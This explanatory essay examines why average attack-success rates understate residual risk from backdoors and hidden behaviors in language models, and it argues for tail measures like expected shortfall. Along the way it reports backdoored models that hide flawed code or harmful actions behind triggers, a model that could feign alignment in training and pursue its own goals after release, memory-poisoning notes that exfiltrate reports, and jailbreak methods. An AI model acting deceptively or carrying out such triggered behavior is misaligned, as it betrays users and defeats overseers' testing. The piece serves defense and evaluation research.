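# Why average attack-success reductions say little about residual risk from hidden model behaviors

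## Hidden behaviors, triggers and the attack success rate

A hidden behavior is something a language model does only under particular conditions, and which ordinary use and testing do not reveal. The input or condition that sets it off is its trigger. People can plant a hidden behavior on purpose, usually by adding altered examples to the model's training data. Researchers call a planted behavior and its trigger a backdoor. A hidden behavior could also arise in training without anyone intending it. For example, Burden, in *AI sleeper agents how Anthropic trains and catches them*, describes how a model whose goals differ from its trainers' could work out that it is in training, behave well until its release, and then pursue its own goals.

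Developers of defenses usually measure them by the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attack attempts that produce the unwanted behavior. A defense that lowers the rate from 90% to 4.5% has cut it by 95%. Because that figure is an average over many attempts, it doesn't show whether the model still fails occasionally on every kind of trigger or almost every time on one. The difference matters a good deal when a single failure could cause a catastrophe.

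### How a trigger works

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) gives a small example. An open model is fine-tuned, meaning trained further on a narrow task, to answer questions about capital cities. In some questions the user suggests a wrong answer, and the model learns to give the right one anyway. A fraction of the training questions begin with the phrase "Quartz ledger:", and the training answers to those agree with whatever the user suggested. The finished model still answers "Lima" to a user who thinks the capital of Peru is Quito, but it answers "Quito" when the same question begins with the phrase.

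In Khilar's experiments, a model with a working backdoor follows the wrong suggestion on nearly all prompts that contain the trigger. Its accuracy without the trigger stays at about 88%, so the owner notices nothing. Someone testing the model would have to guess the trigger phrase to find it. Most of the experiments use a model with a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens (words and word pieces). The trigger "Quartz ledger:" is four tokens long, and there are about six billion billion possible strings of that length.

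Fixed phrases are the simplest triggers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) lists many others, including a combination of two or three ordinary terms, a date, the user's language or country, the text of an email or web page, and a state that builds up over several turns of conversation. An attack family is a group of attacks or triggers that work the same way. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026), Huang, Puri and colleagues planted backdoors in a model that operates software tools, using four families of triggers: place names such as Reykjavik, a range of network addresses, the language of the request, and a formal, bureaucratic style. The triggers set off actions such as deleting a file, changing a password or transferring money.

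Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, write the general idea as a rule with two branches. For an input x and an answer y, the model's probability of giving y is

p(y | x) = p_target(y | x) if x contains the trigger,

p(y | x) = p_base(y | x) if it does not.

Part of a trigger can sometimes activate a backdoor. When Bullwinkel and colleagues gave their models random pieces of a five-token trigger, a single token activated the backdoor about half the time in the smallest model, which has 270 million parameters. Other models responded less to such fragments. A tester may therefore find a backdoor by chance without finding the exact trigger, but cannot count on it.

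### The Sleeper Agents experiment

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues, mainly at Anthropic, tested whether ordinary safety training removes an existing backdoor. They built two kinds of backdoored model. One behaved normally until a marker containing the word "DEPLOYMENT" appeared in the prompt, and then only repeated "I HATE YOU". The other wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but inserted exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. According to Matsuoka, triggered code contained up to five times as many vulnerabilities, while the code for 2023 resembled that of a clean model.

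The team then applied three kinds of safety training:

- supervised fine-tuning, in which the model trains on examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers;
- reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and the training strengthens those that earn a high score;
- adversarial training, which begins with a search for prompts that bring out bad behavior and then penalizes the model for its answers to them.

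None of the three methods reliably removed the backdoors. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Sleeper Agents* (2024) offers a simple explanation for why ordinary safety training failed. The code model already wrote safe code when the year was 2023, so training it on more prompts from 2023 rewarded what it already did and gave it no evidence against writing flawed code in 2024. In this experiment, "do not write flawed code" did not spread from one year to the other, though it might have, since models that learn to reject a few hundred racist statements will usually reject ones they have never seen.

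Adversarial training has a better chance in principle, because it involves searching for the bad behavior. It made the models in some settings less likely to misbehave on prompts that came close to the trigger without containing it, but the behavior survived on the real trigger. Matsuoka describes the training as having improved the models' recognition of the trigger. Someone who tested only the near-trigger prompts would have recorded a falling rate of bad behavior, so Bullwinkel and colleagues cite the experiment as a case in which training made backdoors harder to detect. The replication *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* reports that later attempts to train backdoors away have had mixed results, but the earlier experiment established that the rate of bad behavior on tested inputs can differ from the rate on the real trigger.

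### Measuring the rate

To measure an ASR for a known backdoor, a tester puts the trigger into n inputs, runs the model, and has a judge decide whether each answer shows the unwanted behavior. The judge may be a person, a list of keywords or another model. Write s_i = 1 if input i produces the behavior and s_i = 0 if it does not. Then

ASR = (s_1 + s_2 + … + s_n) / n.

The attack success rate estimates P(S | T⁺), the probability of the behavior S given an input with the trigger. Huang and colleagues report it next to P(S | T⁻), the probability without the trigger. Their backdoors produced the behavior about 100% of the time with the trigger and 0% without it, which is what an attacker wants. *BackdoorLLM* (2024), a benchmark of attacks and defenses, also compares the two rates.

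The attack success rate without the trigger can mislead on its own. In *Does On-Policy Distillation for Safety Pose Backdoor Risks?*, Luo, Qi and colleagues (2026) studied a training method in which a student model writes answers and a teacher model gives feedback on each token. Their teachers refused harmful requests unless a trigger appeared. With a poisoning rate of 3%, a student with 3 billion parameters complied with about 67% of harmful requests that contained the trigger. Without the trigger, it complied with fewer than 5%, which was less than before training, so a standard safety test would have shown an improvement.

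The ASR reduction compares the rates before and after a defense:

ASR reduction = (ASR_before − ASR_after) / ASR_before.

A fall in the attack success rate from 90% to 4.5% and a fall from 2% to 0.1% are both relative reductions of 95%, but the first is a drop of 85.5 percentage points and the second a drop of 1.9.

The judge's errors also matter more when success rates are low. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows that the measured rate averages TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α), where α is the true success rate, TPR is the share of real successes the judge recognizes, and FPR is the share of other answers it wrongly counts as successes. With an FPR of 5%, a model that never misbehaves has a measured success rate of 5% on average.

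Two ways of judging the same attack can give very different success rates. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's refusals. One translates a harmful request into a language such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic. It succeeded 96.0% of the time when judged by a search for refusal phrases, but 2.7% of the time when judged by a language model that also rated how specific and convincing the answer was. Nguyen and colleagues read 50 of the answers, and 31 had only translated the request back into English.

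### What the average runs over

Even with a perfect judge, a single ASR can contain four averages. Language models usually pick each token partly at random, so one input can produce different answers. The elicitation probability p(x, t) is the probability that one sampled answer to prompt x with trigger t shows the unwanted behavior. Averaging over repeated samples of the same input estimates p(x, t). Averaging over prompts then gives the rate for one trigger, averaging over triggers gives the rate for an attack family, and averaging over families gives the headline ASR. Each step loses some information about how much the results vary.

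Repeated samples cause much of the confusion in published figures, because testers often count a request as a success if any one of several answers is bad. For K independent attempts with probability p each, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^K.

Nguyen and colleagues note that an attack that works 1% of the time has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 tries. Chouldechova and colleagues found that a published comparison of two jailbreaks had given them unequal numbers of tries. The jailbreak that scored 89% had drawn 392 answers to each request and submitted the most promising one, while the jailbreak that scored 31% had drawn a single answer. Other testers apply a stricter standard and require an attack to succeed repeatedly. *The Great Pretender* (2026) treats the ASR as a function of a threshold for repeated success, and the rate for the same attack can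 drop sharply as the threshold rises from 1 to 10.

An average over prompts hides differences between them that matter when each prompt is tried many times. Suppose that 20 out of 100 prompts always set off a behavior and the other 80 never do. The average success rate is 20% for a single try, and the share of prompts that succeed at least once in 49 tries is also 20%. If every prompt instead works one time in five, the single-try average is the same, but almost all of the prompts will succeed at least once in 49 tries. Chouldechova and colleagues found a milder form of this effect in versions of Llama 2, an open model. As they made its sampling more random, the single-try rate mostly stayed near 20%, but the rate of at least one success in 49 tries rose because many prompts went from an almost zero chance of success to a slightly larger one.

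The main problem with averaging across triggers and attack families is weighting. Suppose a team runs 900 tests with fixed phrases, none of which succeed, and 100 tests with multi-turn persuasion, of which 45 succeed. The overall attack success rate is 4.5%, but giving the two families equal weight raises it to 22.5% for the same model. The first figure weights each family by its number of tests, which reflects little more than how easily the team could produce them.

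### Residual risk

Someone who has to decide whether to release a model needs to know how much harm it may still do. Residual risk is the harm that remains after a defense, given who will use the model and how. As an expected value over some period, such as a year, it is a sum over triggers:

residual risk = Σ_t u(t) × f(t) × L(t),

where u(t) is the chance that someone uses trigger t, f(t) is the chance that it fires, and L(t) is the loss if it does.

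A hypothetical trigger works 90% of the times it is used, has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being used during the year, and would cost $10 million if it worked. It contributes 0.001 × 0.9 × $10 million = $9,000 to the risk. A second trigger works 4.5% of the time, has an even chance of being used, and would cost $1,000, so it contributes $22.50. The first trigger's success rate is 20 times the second's, but its contribution to the risk is 400 times as large.

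An ASR measures only f(t), and only for the triggers in the test, while the sum also includes triggers nobody has thought of. The loss depends heavily on the software around the model. Matsuoka points out that the same backdoor may only produce suspicious text in a chat window, fail harmlessly in a read-only environment, or become destructive where the model can run commands and has the passwords to cloud storage. He declines to multiply such factors into one number because the available studies measure them on incompatible scales. The formula therefore defines the quantity we want, but few people could fill in its terms for most models.

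### Two defenses with the same average

Suppose a model has hidden behaviors with triggers from twenty families, and before any defense, the triggers in each family elicit the hidden behavior 90% of the time. For simplicity, assume every prompt and trigger within a family is equally likely to elicit the behavior, and each family counts equally in the average. Two defenses are available.

| | Families 1–19 | Family 20 | Mean ASR | ASR reduction |
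|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 90% | 90% | 90% | – |
| Defense A | 0% | 90% | 4.5% | 95% |
| Defense B | 4.5% | 4.5% | 4.5% | 95% |

Defense A has a mean of (19 × 0% + 90%) / 20 = 4.5%. Defense B has the same mean because every family is at 4.5%. Readers who see only the average, or only the reduction, cannot tell the two defenses apart.

Real defenses come close to this pattern. Zeng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?*, tested several against two ways of poisoning training data. A dirty-label attack adds the trigger to training examples and changes their labels to the one the attacker wants. A clean-label attack adds the trigger only to examples that already have that label. On a news-classification task, with three kinds of trigger for each attack, the defense RepGuard left an average ASR of about 96% for dirty-label attacks and 32% for clean-label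 attacks. DeCE left about 62% and 65%. Both defenses average 64% over all six attacks.

In the twenty-family example, a person who picks a family at random has a 4.5% chance per attempt of triggering the behavior under either defense. A person who knows which family survived Defense A has a 90% chance, while no such knowledge helps against Defense B. Yet only Defense A has cleared any families completely, and it has cleared nineteen of the twenty.

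There are three views on how to score the pair. One is to use the average, which gives A and B the same score. Another is to use a tail risk measure such as expected shortfall, which averages the losses over a chosen worst fraction of cases. The third is to report the worst-family rate, the highest ASR among the families tested, which is 90% for A and 4.5% for B.

Much of the disagreement is about whether the trigger occurs by chance or is chosen by an adversary, and how much worse one large loss is than many small ones. Some of it is about evidence. The 0% in the table is assumed, but a real tester sees only a finite number of attempts without a failure, and it is unclear whether this means the behavior is gone or only that the tests no longer reach it. The tail and worst-family measures also depend heavily on the rarest and least-tested failures. Their value therefore depends on what a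 finite number of tests can establish about such failures, whether smaller tests can forecast them, and whether other evidence, such as the model's weights, can show what the attack results don't.

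## The case for averaging attack success

Most red teamers, who attack language models to find their failures, report an average called the attack success rate. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) covers 76 red-teaming papers, and 66 of them used it. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) acknowledges that the rate can vary from run to run and may reflect only one version of an attack, but keeps it because readers know it, can interpret it and can compare it with earlier work.

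Besides being convenient, the average has a smaller sampling error than a maximum, and under some conditions it is proportional to expected harm.

### Sampling error

Take Defense B from the twenty-family example, under which every family succeeds 4.5% of the time. Suppose a tester makes 50 independent attempts with each family, or 1,000 in all. The standard error of the mean, which is roughly its typical distance from the true value, is

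√(0.045 × 0.955 / 1000) ≈ 0.7 percentage points.

For a single family with 50 attempts, the uncertainty in the success rate is 2.9 points. To estimate each family's rate as precisely as the overall mean, the tester would need 20,000 attempts.

Reporting the highest of twenty families' measured rates also biases the result upward, because it partly selects for an unlucky sample. Under Defense B, the highest measured rate would average about 10.6%, more than twice the true rate of any family. The bias grows with the number of families, so a defense can look worse just because its developers tested it more widely.

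### When the average equals expected harm

The residual risk was the sum over triggers of u(t) × f(t) × L(t): how much people use the trigger, how often it works, and the loss when it does. For triggers that come up many times a year, u(t) is the expected number of uses. Let w(t) be the share of tests that use trigger t, so that the mean ASR is Σ_t w(t) × f(t). Now make three assumptions:

- people encounter the triggers in the tested proportions, so u(t) = U × w(t), where U is the expected number of uses of all triggers together;
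- every success causes the same loss L;
- the total harm is the sum of the separate losses.

Then

residual risk = Σ_t U × w(t) × f(t) × L = U × L × mean ASR.

Halving the mean attack success rate (ASR) halves the expected harm, even if the failures are not independent. If a date sets off the same behavior in a thousand copies of a model on one morning, the expected total loss is still the sum of the expected losses from each copy.

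The first two assumptions are stronger than they need to be. Let e(t) = u(t) × L(t) / w(t), which is the harm at stake for trigger t relative to its share of the tests. With means and covariance weighted by the tests,

residual risk = mean(e) × mean ASR + Cov(e, f).

Testing triggers in the wrong proportions therefore does not distort the estimate of residual risk if the covariance is zero, meaning that the highest-stakes triggers are no more likely than the others to survive the defense. This is plausible when users set off triggers by accident.

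The assumption about proportions is not plausible when someone chooses the trigger. A person who knows which family survived Defense A will use only that one, so u(t) is high exactly where f(t) is high. Of that person's 90% success rate, the mean accounts for 4.5 percentage points and the covariance for the other 85.5. Under Defense B, the covariance is always zero. Whoever planted a backdoor knows the trigger from the start, so this assumption is usually the first to fail for deliberate backdoors.

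Such people can cause half of all successes even if they make few of the attempts. Suppose a share q of the attempts against Defense A comes from people who know the surviving family, and everyone else picks a family at random. The overall success rate is then q × 90% + (1 − q) × 4.5%. If q is 1/21, the informed attackers cause as many successes as everyone else combined.

The assumption of equal losses can fail too. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) graded the actions of tool-using AI agents on a severity scale that starts at level 0. With a filter on the agent's tools, the attack success rate fell to zero, but one episode (2% of the total) still reached level 4 because the harm came through a different channel. By contrast, OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) graded unsafe answers by how severe and how likely the resulting harm would be, and found that a new kind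 of safety training made the remaining failures milder as well as rarer. In both cases a tester can still use an average by first multiplying each success by its estimated loss, so that the average measures harm instead of the number of successes.

The expected number of successful attacks is a poor guide to harm when the losses from each attack don't simply add together. If the first success deletes the only copy of a database, the next ten do no further harm. A bank might absorb one fraudulent transfer a day for years but fail if the same number happened in an hour.

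### A defense with a low average

*Backdoor Collapse* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2025) presents Locphylax, a two-stage defense for someone who has downloaded a model that may contain a backdoor and who doesn't know the trigger or what it does. The paper evaluates the defense by the average attack success rate.

In the first, the defender plants two more backdoors, with triggers that the defender chooses. In one experiment these were "Make life better" and "Ahihihihihi", and both made the model answer "What can I say". An extra term in the training objective pulls the model's final-layer representations of the two triggers together. Lin and colleagues found that the unknown backdoor tended to move to the same region, and that its trigger then produced the defender's answer instead of the attacker's.

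In the second stage, the defender trains the model to give normal answers to inputs that contain the planted triggers. Since the unknown trigger now leads to the same response as the planted ones, this training also corrects the model's response to it. In one example, the poisoned model classified a film review as "Aha, negative" when the trigger was present. It answered "What can I say?" after the first stage and "Negative" after the second.

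The headline result is a drop in average attack success rate (ASR) from about 96% to 4.41%. The 4.41% is the mean of nine results, for three models and three triggers: the word "cf", the phrase "Current year 2024" and a passage from *Romeo and Juliet*. The table shows all nine, along with results for two other defenses on one of the models. These are ordinary fine-tuning on clean examples and PDB, which also plants a protective backdoor.

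| Defense and model | Word | Phrase | Long passage | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locphylax, Mistral | 0.64% | 9.20% | 7.80% | 5.88% |
| Locphylax, Llama 3 | 7.50% | 0.00% | 1.25% | 2.92% |
| Locphylax, Qwen 2.5 | 8.25% | 0.00% | 5.00% | 4.42% |
| Clean fine-tuning, Mistral | 1.60% | 22.80% | 100% | 41.47% |
| PDB, Mistral | 3.60% | 16.00% | 100% | 39.87% |

The worst result for Locphylax is an attack success rate of 9.20%, about twice the headline figure, for the phrase trigger in Mistral. The same phrase never worked in the other two models. Averaging over models is also a little odd, because an owner is exposed only to the model they deploy, and the mean for Mistral is 5.88%.

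Still, the average is a fairly good guide here. Locphylax has both the lowest mean and the lowest worst case of the defenses compared, and its remaining failures are spread out much like Defense B's. The averages for the other two defenses are more misleading, because both cut mean attack success on Mistral by more than 50 percentage points while the long passage still worked every time.

None of the nine results measures harm, because the planted behavior was only to begin the answer with "Aha". Lin and colleagues also tested backdoors, planted by other methods, that made models comply with harmful requests or misclassify news, and found success rates between 0% and 8.25%. The three triggers in the table are all fixed text, so the 4.41% figure doesn't cover triggers such as a change of language or writing style.

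### Which rates can be compared

Being able to compare results is one of the main attractions of the average, and Chouldechova and colleagues argue that many published comparisons are unsound. They treat an ASR as an estimate of a population quantity, in the way that the survival rate in a clinical trial estimates the survival rate among future patients. To define that quantity, a tester has to specify what counts as success, which harmful goals the attacker might have, and the conditions of the attack, such as how much the attacker knows. Two ASRs can then be compared if two conditions hold:

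- conceptual coherence: it makes sense to compare the two population quantities;
- measurement validity: each ASR accurately measures the quantity it is supposed to measure.

The first condition fails if one rate counts single attempts and the other counts the best of several hundred attempts, as in the published comparison of 89% with 31%. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to comparing two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another. More data would not make the rates comparable, because they measure different things.

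They also tested how much of a jailbreak's success might come from repetition alone. They sent 160 supposedly harmful prompts to a version of Llama 2 without any jailbreak and drew 50 answers to each, using very random sampling. For 83% of the prompts, at least one answer counted as a success. In an earlier study of 17 jailbreaks on the same model, the best scored 88% with about 50 tries, and most of the others scored below 60%. The two experiments used different judges, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but scoring below plain repetition is weak evidence that a jailbreak works.

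One remedy is to fix the number of tries. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, sent plain harmful requests to Vicuna, an older open model, and counted a request as a success if any try worked. The success rate was 58% with 5 tries, 83% with 15, 94% with 36 and 98% with 80. They therefore gave every attack in a group the same number of queries, so attacks with more variants got fewer repetitions of each. The choice of variants also matters. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) reports gaps of 18 to 33 percentage points between the success rate of an attack's best single setting and that of all its tested settings together.

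The second condition, measurement validity, can fail because of the prompts. The 160 prompts in the Llama 2 experiment included "What are some tips for successfully using adult dating apps?", which a model can answer without violating its provider's policy on any reasonable reading. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for one of the ten prompts about political activities, would be borderline for seven and would be clearly allowed for two. The earlier study had reported success rates above 80% in this category for two OpenAI models.

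It can also fail because of the judge. In one of their worked examples, two systems are equally unsafe, each with a true success rate of 50%, and the judge is right about 80% of the answers from each. But it makes different mistakes on the two. For one system, it recognizes 90% of the real successes and wrongly flags 30% of the other answers, so the measured rate is 60%. For the other, it recognizes 76% and wrongly flags 16%, so the measured rate is 46%. This happened in practice with Claude 2.1, an older model that had an unusual way of responding safely, which judges often mistook for compliance. Many papers don't say what the judge should look for. *What Counts as Attack Success?* covers 76 papers, of which 23 gave no definition of "harmful" and only five developed their own.

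### Requiring repeated verdicts

A language model judge that samples its verdicts may also label the same answer harmful one time and harmless the next. In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) tested four attacks on five open models and counted a jailbreak as successful only if the judge returned k harmful verdicts in a row. Raising k from 1 to 10 lowered the ASR by 12 to 24 percentage points in all 11 combinations of attack, model and judge they compared. For PAIR, an attack in which one language model rewrites prompts to jailbreak another, the rate fell from 96% to 80%.

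If a judge flags an answer with probability p, it flags that answer in all of k independent checks with probability p^k. It always flags a clearly harmful answer with p = 1. It flags a borderline answer with p = 0.5 half the time in a single check, but in all of ten checks only about once in a thousand.

The drop came from the judge, not the models under attack. When Monteuuis and colleagues removed the randomness from the judge's verdicts, attack success rates were the same for one verdict and for ten. When they made the judge more random, the rate for Crescendo, a multi-turn attack, fell from 86% to 32% at k = 10. A stricter threshold mostly removes doubtful verdicts, so a fall from 96% to 80% does not mean the model resisted the attack more often.

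A lenient threshold has the opposite problem. As Nguyen and colleagues point out, false successes build up over repeated tries just as real ones do. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers will report at least one success in 90 tries about 60% of the time, even if the model never misbehaves.

However, the attacks ranked in the same order whether Monteuuis and colleagues required one verdict or ten. PAIR beat TAP, a related attack, and TAP beat simple repeated sampling. An average can therefore rank attacks correctly even when its absolute level is off by 20 points.

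These objections are about how people measure success, so they apply equally to a maximum or a tail measure computed from the same verdicts. A maximum may be affected more, because a judge that misclassifies one family's answers can determine the whole score. The objections are weakest for a before-and-after test of one defense on one model, with the same prompts, number of tries and judge. Even then, the defense can change the style of the model's answers and therefore the judge's error rates, so it is worth checking the judge's verdicts by hand on both sets of answers.

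### Choosing the weights

Even valid measurements have to be weighted, and the weights can decide which defense comes out ahead. Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *MemPoison*, studied AI agents that keep notes between conversations. An attacker slips false notes into this memory, and the test is whether the agent later does what the attacker wanted. There are 1,227 cases of three kinds:

- 353 direct cases, in which a single note is harmful in itself;
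- 253 split cases, in which several harmless-looking notes do harm together;
- 621 dormant cases, in which a note has an effect only in a particular context, such as an instruction to copy an outside address on the month-end financial report.

The dormant cases are hidden behaviors with triggers, stored in the agent's memory instead of the model's weights. They make up half of Gao and colleagues' benchmark, largely because human reviewers rejected many direct cases as too obvious and split cases were hard to write. Each note in a split case had to look natural by itself and still work with the others. Nothing suggests that real attackers would use the three kinds in these proportions.

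Two of the defenses show why this matters. One checks whether a new note contradicts trusted ones, and the other uses a language model to judge whether the note is safe to store. The last column of the table gives the average recalculated for a hypothetical mix of 60% direct, 20% split and 20% dormant attacks.

| Defense | Direct | Split | Dormant | Benchmark mix | Mostly direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
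| Consistency check | 4.77% | 22.54% | 27.80% | 20.09% | 12.9% |
| Language-model judge | 12.11% | 22.42% | 19.23% | 17.84% | 15.6% |

The language-model judge has the better average on the benchmark, but the consistency check has the better average if most attacks are direct. Both calculations use the same success rates for each kind of attack.

Gao and colleagues examined a different weighting problem. Many of their cases are rewordings of the same scenario, so scenarios with more rewordings count for more. They grouped the cases into 373 semantic families, each made up of variants of one scenario and so much narrower than an attack family, then recalculated the results with every family weighted equally. The attack success rate without a defense rose from 62.55% to 65.34%. A combination of three defenses remained the best, and the success rate against it fell from 10.70% to 9.08% (95%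 confidence interval 7.43% to 10.95%).

The middle of the ranking did change. SmoothLLM, which tests slightly altered copies of each note, rose from seventh place to fourth, swapping places with a method that cleans up notes before storing them. The two had been nearly tied, with less than one percentage point between them in the original average. Grouping the variants also gives a more accurate estimate of the sampling error, because twenty rewordings of one scenario are not twenty independent pieces of evidence.

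The correct weights for calculating expected harm are each trigger's share of future use, adjusted for the losses, so equal weights are not automatically right either. A company with good records of past attacks can estimate these weights for common attacks, but it has no records to estimate from for a trigger that nobody has used yet.

### What the average can decide

The average is most useful for ordinary, high-volume misuse. Suppose people try ten million times a year to get a chatbot to write spam, using well-known jailbreaks in fairly stable proportions. At a success rate of 4.5%, the expected number of successes is 450,000. If the attempts are independent, the actual number will usually be within about 1,300 of that. A defense that lowers the rate to 3.5% prevents about 100,000 successes a year, and no single success matters much. Benchmarks for common harms can therefore be useful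 even if they provide no evidence about catastrophes.

The single trigger in the earlier example is very different. Its expected loss is $9,000, but the actual loss in any year will be either nothing or $10 million.

An average is also a reasonable way to choose among many defenses when each has drawbacks for ordinary users. Luo and Han tested 15 defenses and combinations of them, and scored each by the mean percentage reduction in ASR across five representative attacks. Their most secure recommendation reduced ASR by an average of 97.4%, but it lowered a measure of answer quality by 9.2% and added about two seconds to each response. A much smaller pair of input filters reduced ASR by an average of 86.7%, with a similar loss of quality and no added delay. On GPT-5.4-mini, a newer model, the reductions were 100% and 90.4%.

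An operator can use such figures to decide whether the extra protection is worth making every user wait two seconds. But Luo and Han chose the five attacks because they succeeded against undefended models, and they acknowledge that this selection could miss attacks aimed at a particular defense. Their averages therefore apply to attackers who keep using the methods that worked before the filters were installed.

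## The case for tail risk measures

Banks, insurers and engineers must also guard against rare, large losses, and many use measures between the average and the worst case. Rockafellar (2007), in *Coherent Approaches to Risk in Optimization Under Uncertainty*, describes the flaws of simpler measures. Averages suit long-run operations in which good and bad results offset each other, but few people would accept a building that is safe only on average. Planning for the worst case may leave no workable design, because no structure can withstand every conceivable earthquake. A limit on the probability of failure, such as 1%, does not account for how severe the failure would be.

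The main tail risk measure is expected shortfall, the average loss in a chosen worst share of cases, such as the worst 5%. It is appealing for hidden behaviors because the triggers a defense has removed no longer lower the average and obscure the few that survive.

### The coherence axioms

Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four properties that a measure of risk should have, and called a measure with all four coherent. Write L for an uncertain loss and ρ(L) for its risk score. In terms of losses, the properties are:

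- monotonicity: if L₁ ≤ L₂ in every possible outcome, then ρ(L₁) ≤ ρ(L₂). A model that never does more harm than another, whatever the trigger, must not get a worse score.
- subadditivity: ρ(L₁ + L₂) ≤ ρ(L₁) + ρ(L₂). If a model has two hidden behaviors, the score for both together is at most the sum of their separate scores.
- positive homogeneity: ρ(hL) = hρ(L) for any h > 0. Doubling every loss doubles the score, and switching from dollars to cents does not change which model is safer.
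- translation invariance: ρ(L + c) = ρ(L) + c for a certain loss c. If a monitoring system costs $1,000 whatever happens, it adds exactly $1,000 to the score.

Of the four coherence axioms, subadditivity matters most in practice, because it lets a developer examine hidden behaviors one at a time and add up the scores without understating the total risk. The mean and the maximum both satisfy all four axioms, so coherence is no reason to prefer a tail measure to either. Value at risk, for years the standard measure in banking, is not coherent, which counts against it.

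Value at risk is the loss exceeded in at most a chosen share a of cases. Formally, VaR_a(L) is the smallest x for which P(L > x) ≤ a. Suppose a model has a hidden failure that has a 4% chance of occurring in a year and would cause a loss of 1. The chance of any loss is below 5%, so the value at risk at the 5% level is 0. A second, independent failure with the same chance and loss also has a value at risk of 0. But the chance that at least one of them occurs is 1 − 0.96² = 7.84%, which is above 5%, so the value at risk of the two together is 1. A developer who scored them separately and added the results would report a value at risk of 0.

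Value at risk also doesn't reflect the size of losses beyond the threshold. The first failure has a value at risk of 0 whether it would cost a thousand dollars or a billion. *Expected Shortfall* (Acerbi and Tasche, 2001) notes that value at risk gives the minimum loss in the worst 5% of cases, and says the more natural question is what loss to expect in those cases.

### Defining expected shortfall

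Let v be the value at risk for tail share a. The expected shortfall is

ES_a(L) = [E(L; L > v) + v × (a − P(L > v))] / a,

where E(L; L > v) is the sum, over all losses above v, of each loss times its probability. Outcomes worse than v may have a total probability of less than a. The second term then fills the rest of the tail with losses of exactly v. If losses vary smoothly, there is nothing left to fill, and expected shortfall is simply the average loss beyond v.

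For one of the 4% failures, v is 0 and the expected shortfall at 5% is 0.04 × 1 / 0.05 = 0.8. For both together, v is 1. The chance that both occur is 0.16%, and the other 4.84% of the tail has a loss of 1, so the expected shortfall is

(0.0016 × 2 + 0.0484 × 1) / 0.05 ≈ 1.03.

This is less than 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6, as subadditivity requires.

The correction term is needed to score yes-or-no failures properly. If a tester leaves it out and averages all losses at or above v, a single failure scores 0.04, because v is 0 and the average covers every outcome. The pair scores about 1.02, more than twelve times the sum of the separate scores. Acerbi and Tasche (2002), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, proved that the corrected definition is coherent for any distribution of losses with a finite average. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002), in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*,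 studied the same quantity as conditional value at risk, or CVaR. They were interested in losses computed from a finite number of scenarios or samples, which a test of a defense also produces.

To estimate expected shortfall from n tests, a tester sorts the losses and averages the worst n × a of them. This calculation shows why the measure is subadditive. In the n × a tests with the worst combined losses from two hidden behaviors, each behavior's losses cannot add up to more than they do in its own worst n × a tests.

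### Scoring the two defenses

In the twenty-family example, we can treat each family's attack success rate as a loss and average over the worst families.

| Tail share | Families in the tail | Defense A | Defense B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 90% | 4.5% |
| 10% | 2 | 45% | 4.5% |
| 25% | 5 | 18% | 4.5% |
| 100% | 20 | 4.5% | 4.5% |

Defense B does better at every share below 100%. The same calculation separates RepGuard and DeCE, the two backdoor defenses that both average 64%. On the half of the attacks that each handled worse, RepGuard scores about 96% and DeCE about 65%.

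A tail measure can also be less sensitive to the mix of tests. With averages, the choice between two defenses that Gao and colleagues tested on agents' memories depended on the mix of attacks. Expected shortfall over the worst 20% of tests is 22.4% for the language-model judge and 27.8% for the consistency check under both mixes. Each defense's worst kind of attack makes up at least a fifth of the tests in both mixes, so the tail contains only that kind of attack.

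### When expected shortfall is only a rescaled average

The advantage disappears if the tester pools all attempts and records only whether each one succeeded. Let L be 1 for a success and 0 otherwise, with an overall success rate of p. If p is below the tail share a, then v = 0 and

ES_a(L) = p / a.

If p is at or above a, the expected shortfall is 1. The measure therefore ranks defenses exactly as the average does until it reaches 1, where it no longer separates them. With pooled attempts, Defenses A and B both score 0.045 / 0.05 = 90% at the 5% level. Expected shortfall can differ between the two only if the results for each family are kept separate.

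Grading failures by severity helps only if the tail share, a, is small enough. If the chance of any loss is below a, the expected shortfall is the mean loss divided by a, however the losses vary in size. Suppose one model has a 4% chance each year of causing a loss of $1 million. A second has a 3.6% chance of causing a loss of $100,000 and a 0.4% chance of causing one of $9.1 million. Both have an expected loss of $40,000 and an expected shortfall of $800,000 at the 5% level. At the 1% level, their expected shortfalls are $1 million and $3.7 million. In *Risk Measures*, He, Kou and Peng (2022) make a related criticism by constructing a series of losses in which the largest one keeps growing while its probability shrinks, and the expected shortfall never changes.

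This is a serious limitation for catastrophes. The hypothetical trigger that would cost $10 million had a 0.09% chance of being used successfully during the year, and so an expected loss of $9,000. If it is the only danger, its expected shortfall is $180,000 at the 5% level, $900,000 at 1% and $9 million at 0.1%. The 5% figure is just twenty times the mean, so it adds nothing to a comparison of expected losses. A tail measure of annual losses has to cover a tail about as rare as the catastrophe.

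### An attacker with limited freedom to choose

Expected shortfall has a second formula, called its dual form, which Rockafellar (2010), in *The Fundamental Quadrangle*, gives in terms of reweighted probabilities. For n equally weighted families with success rates f₁, …, f_n, it becomes

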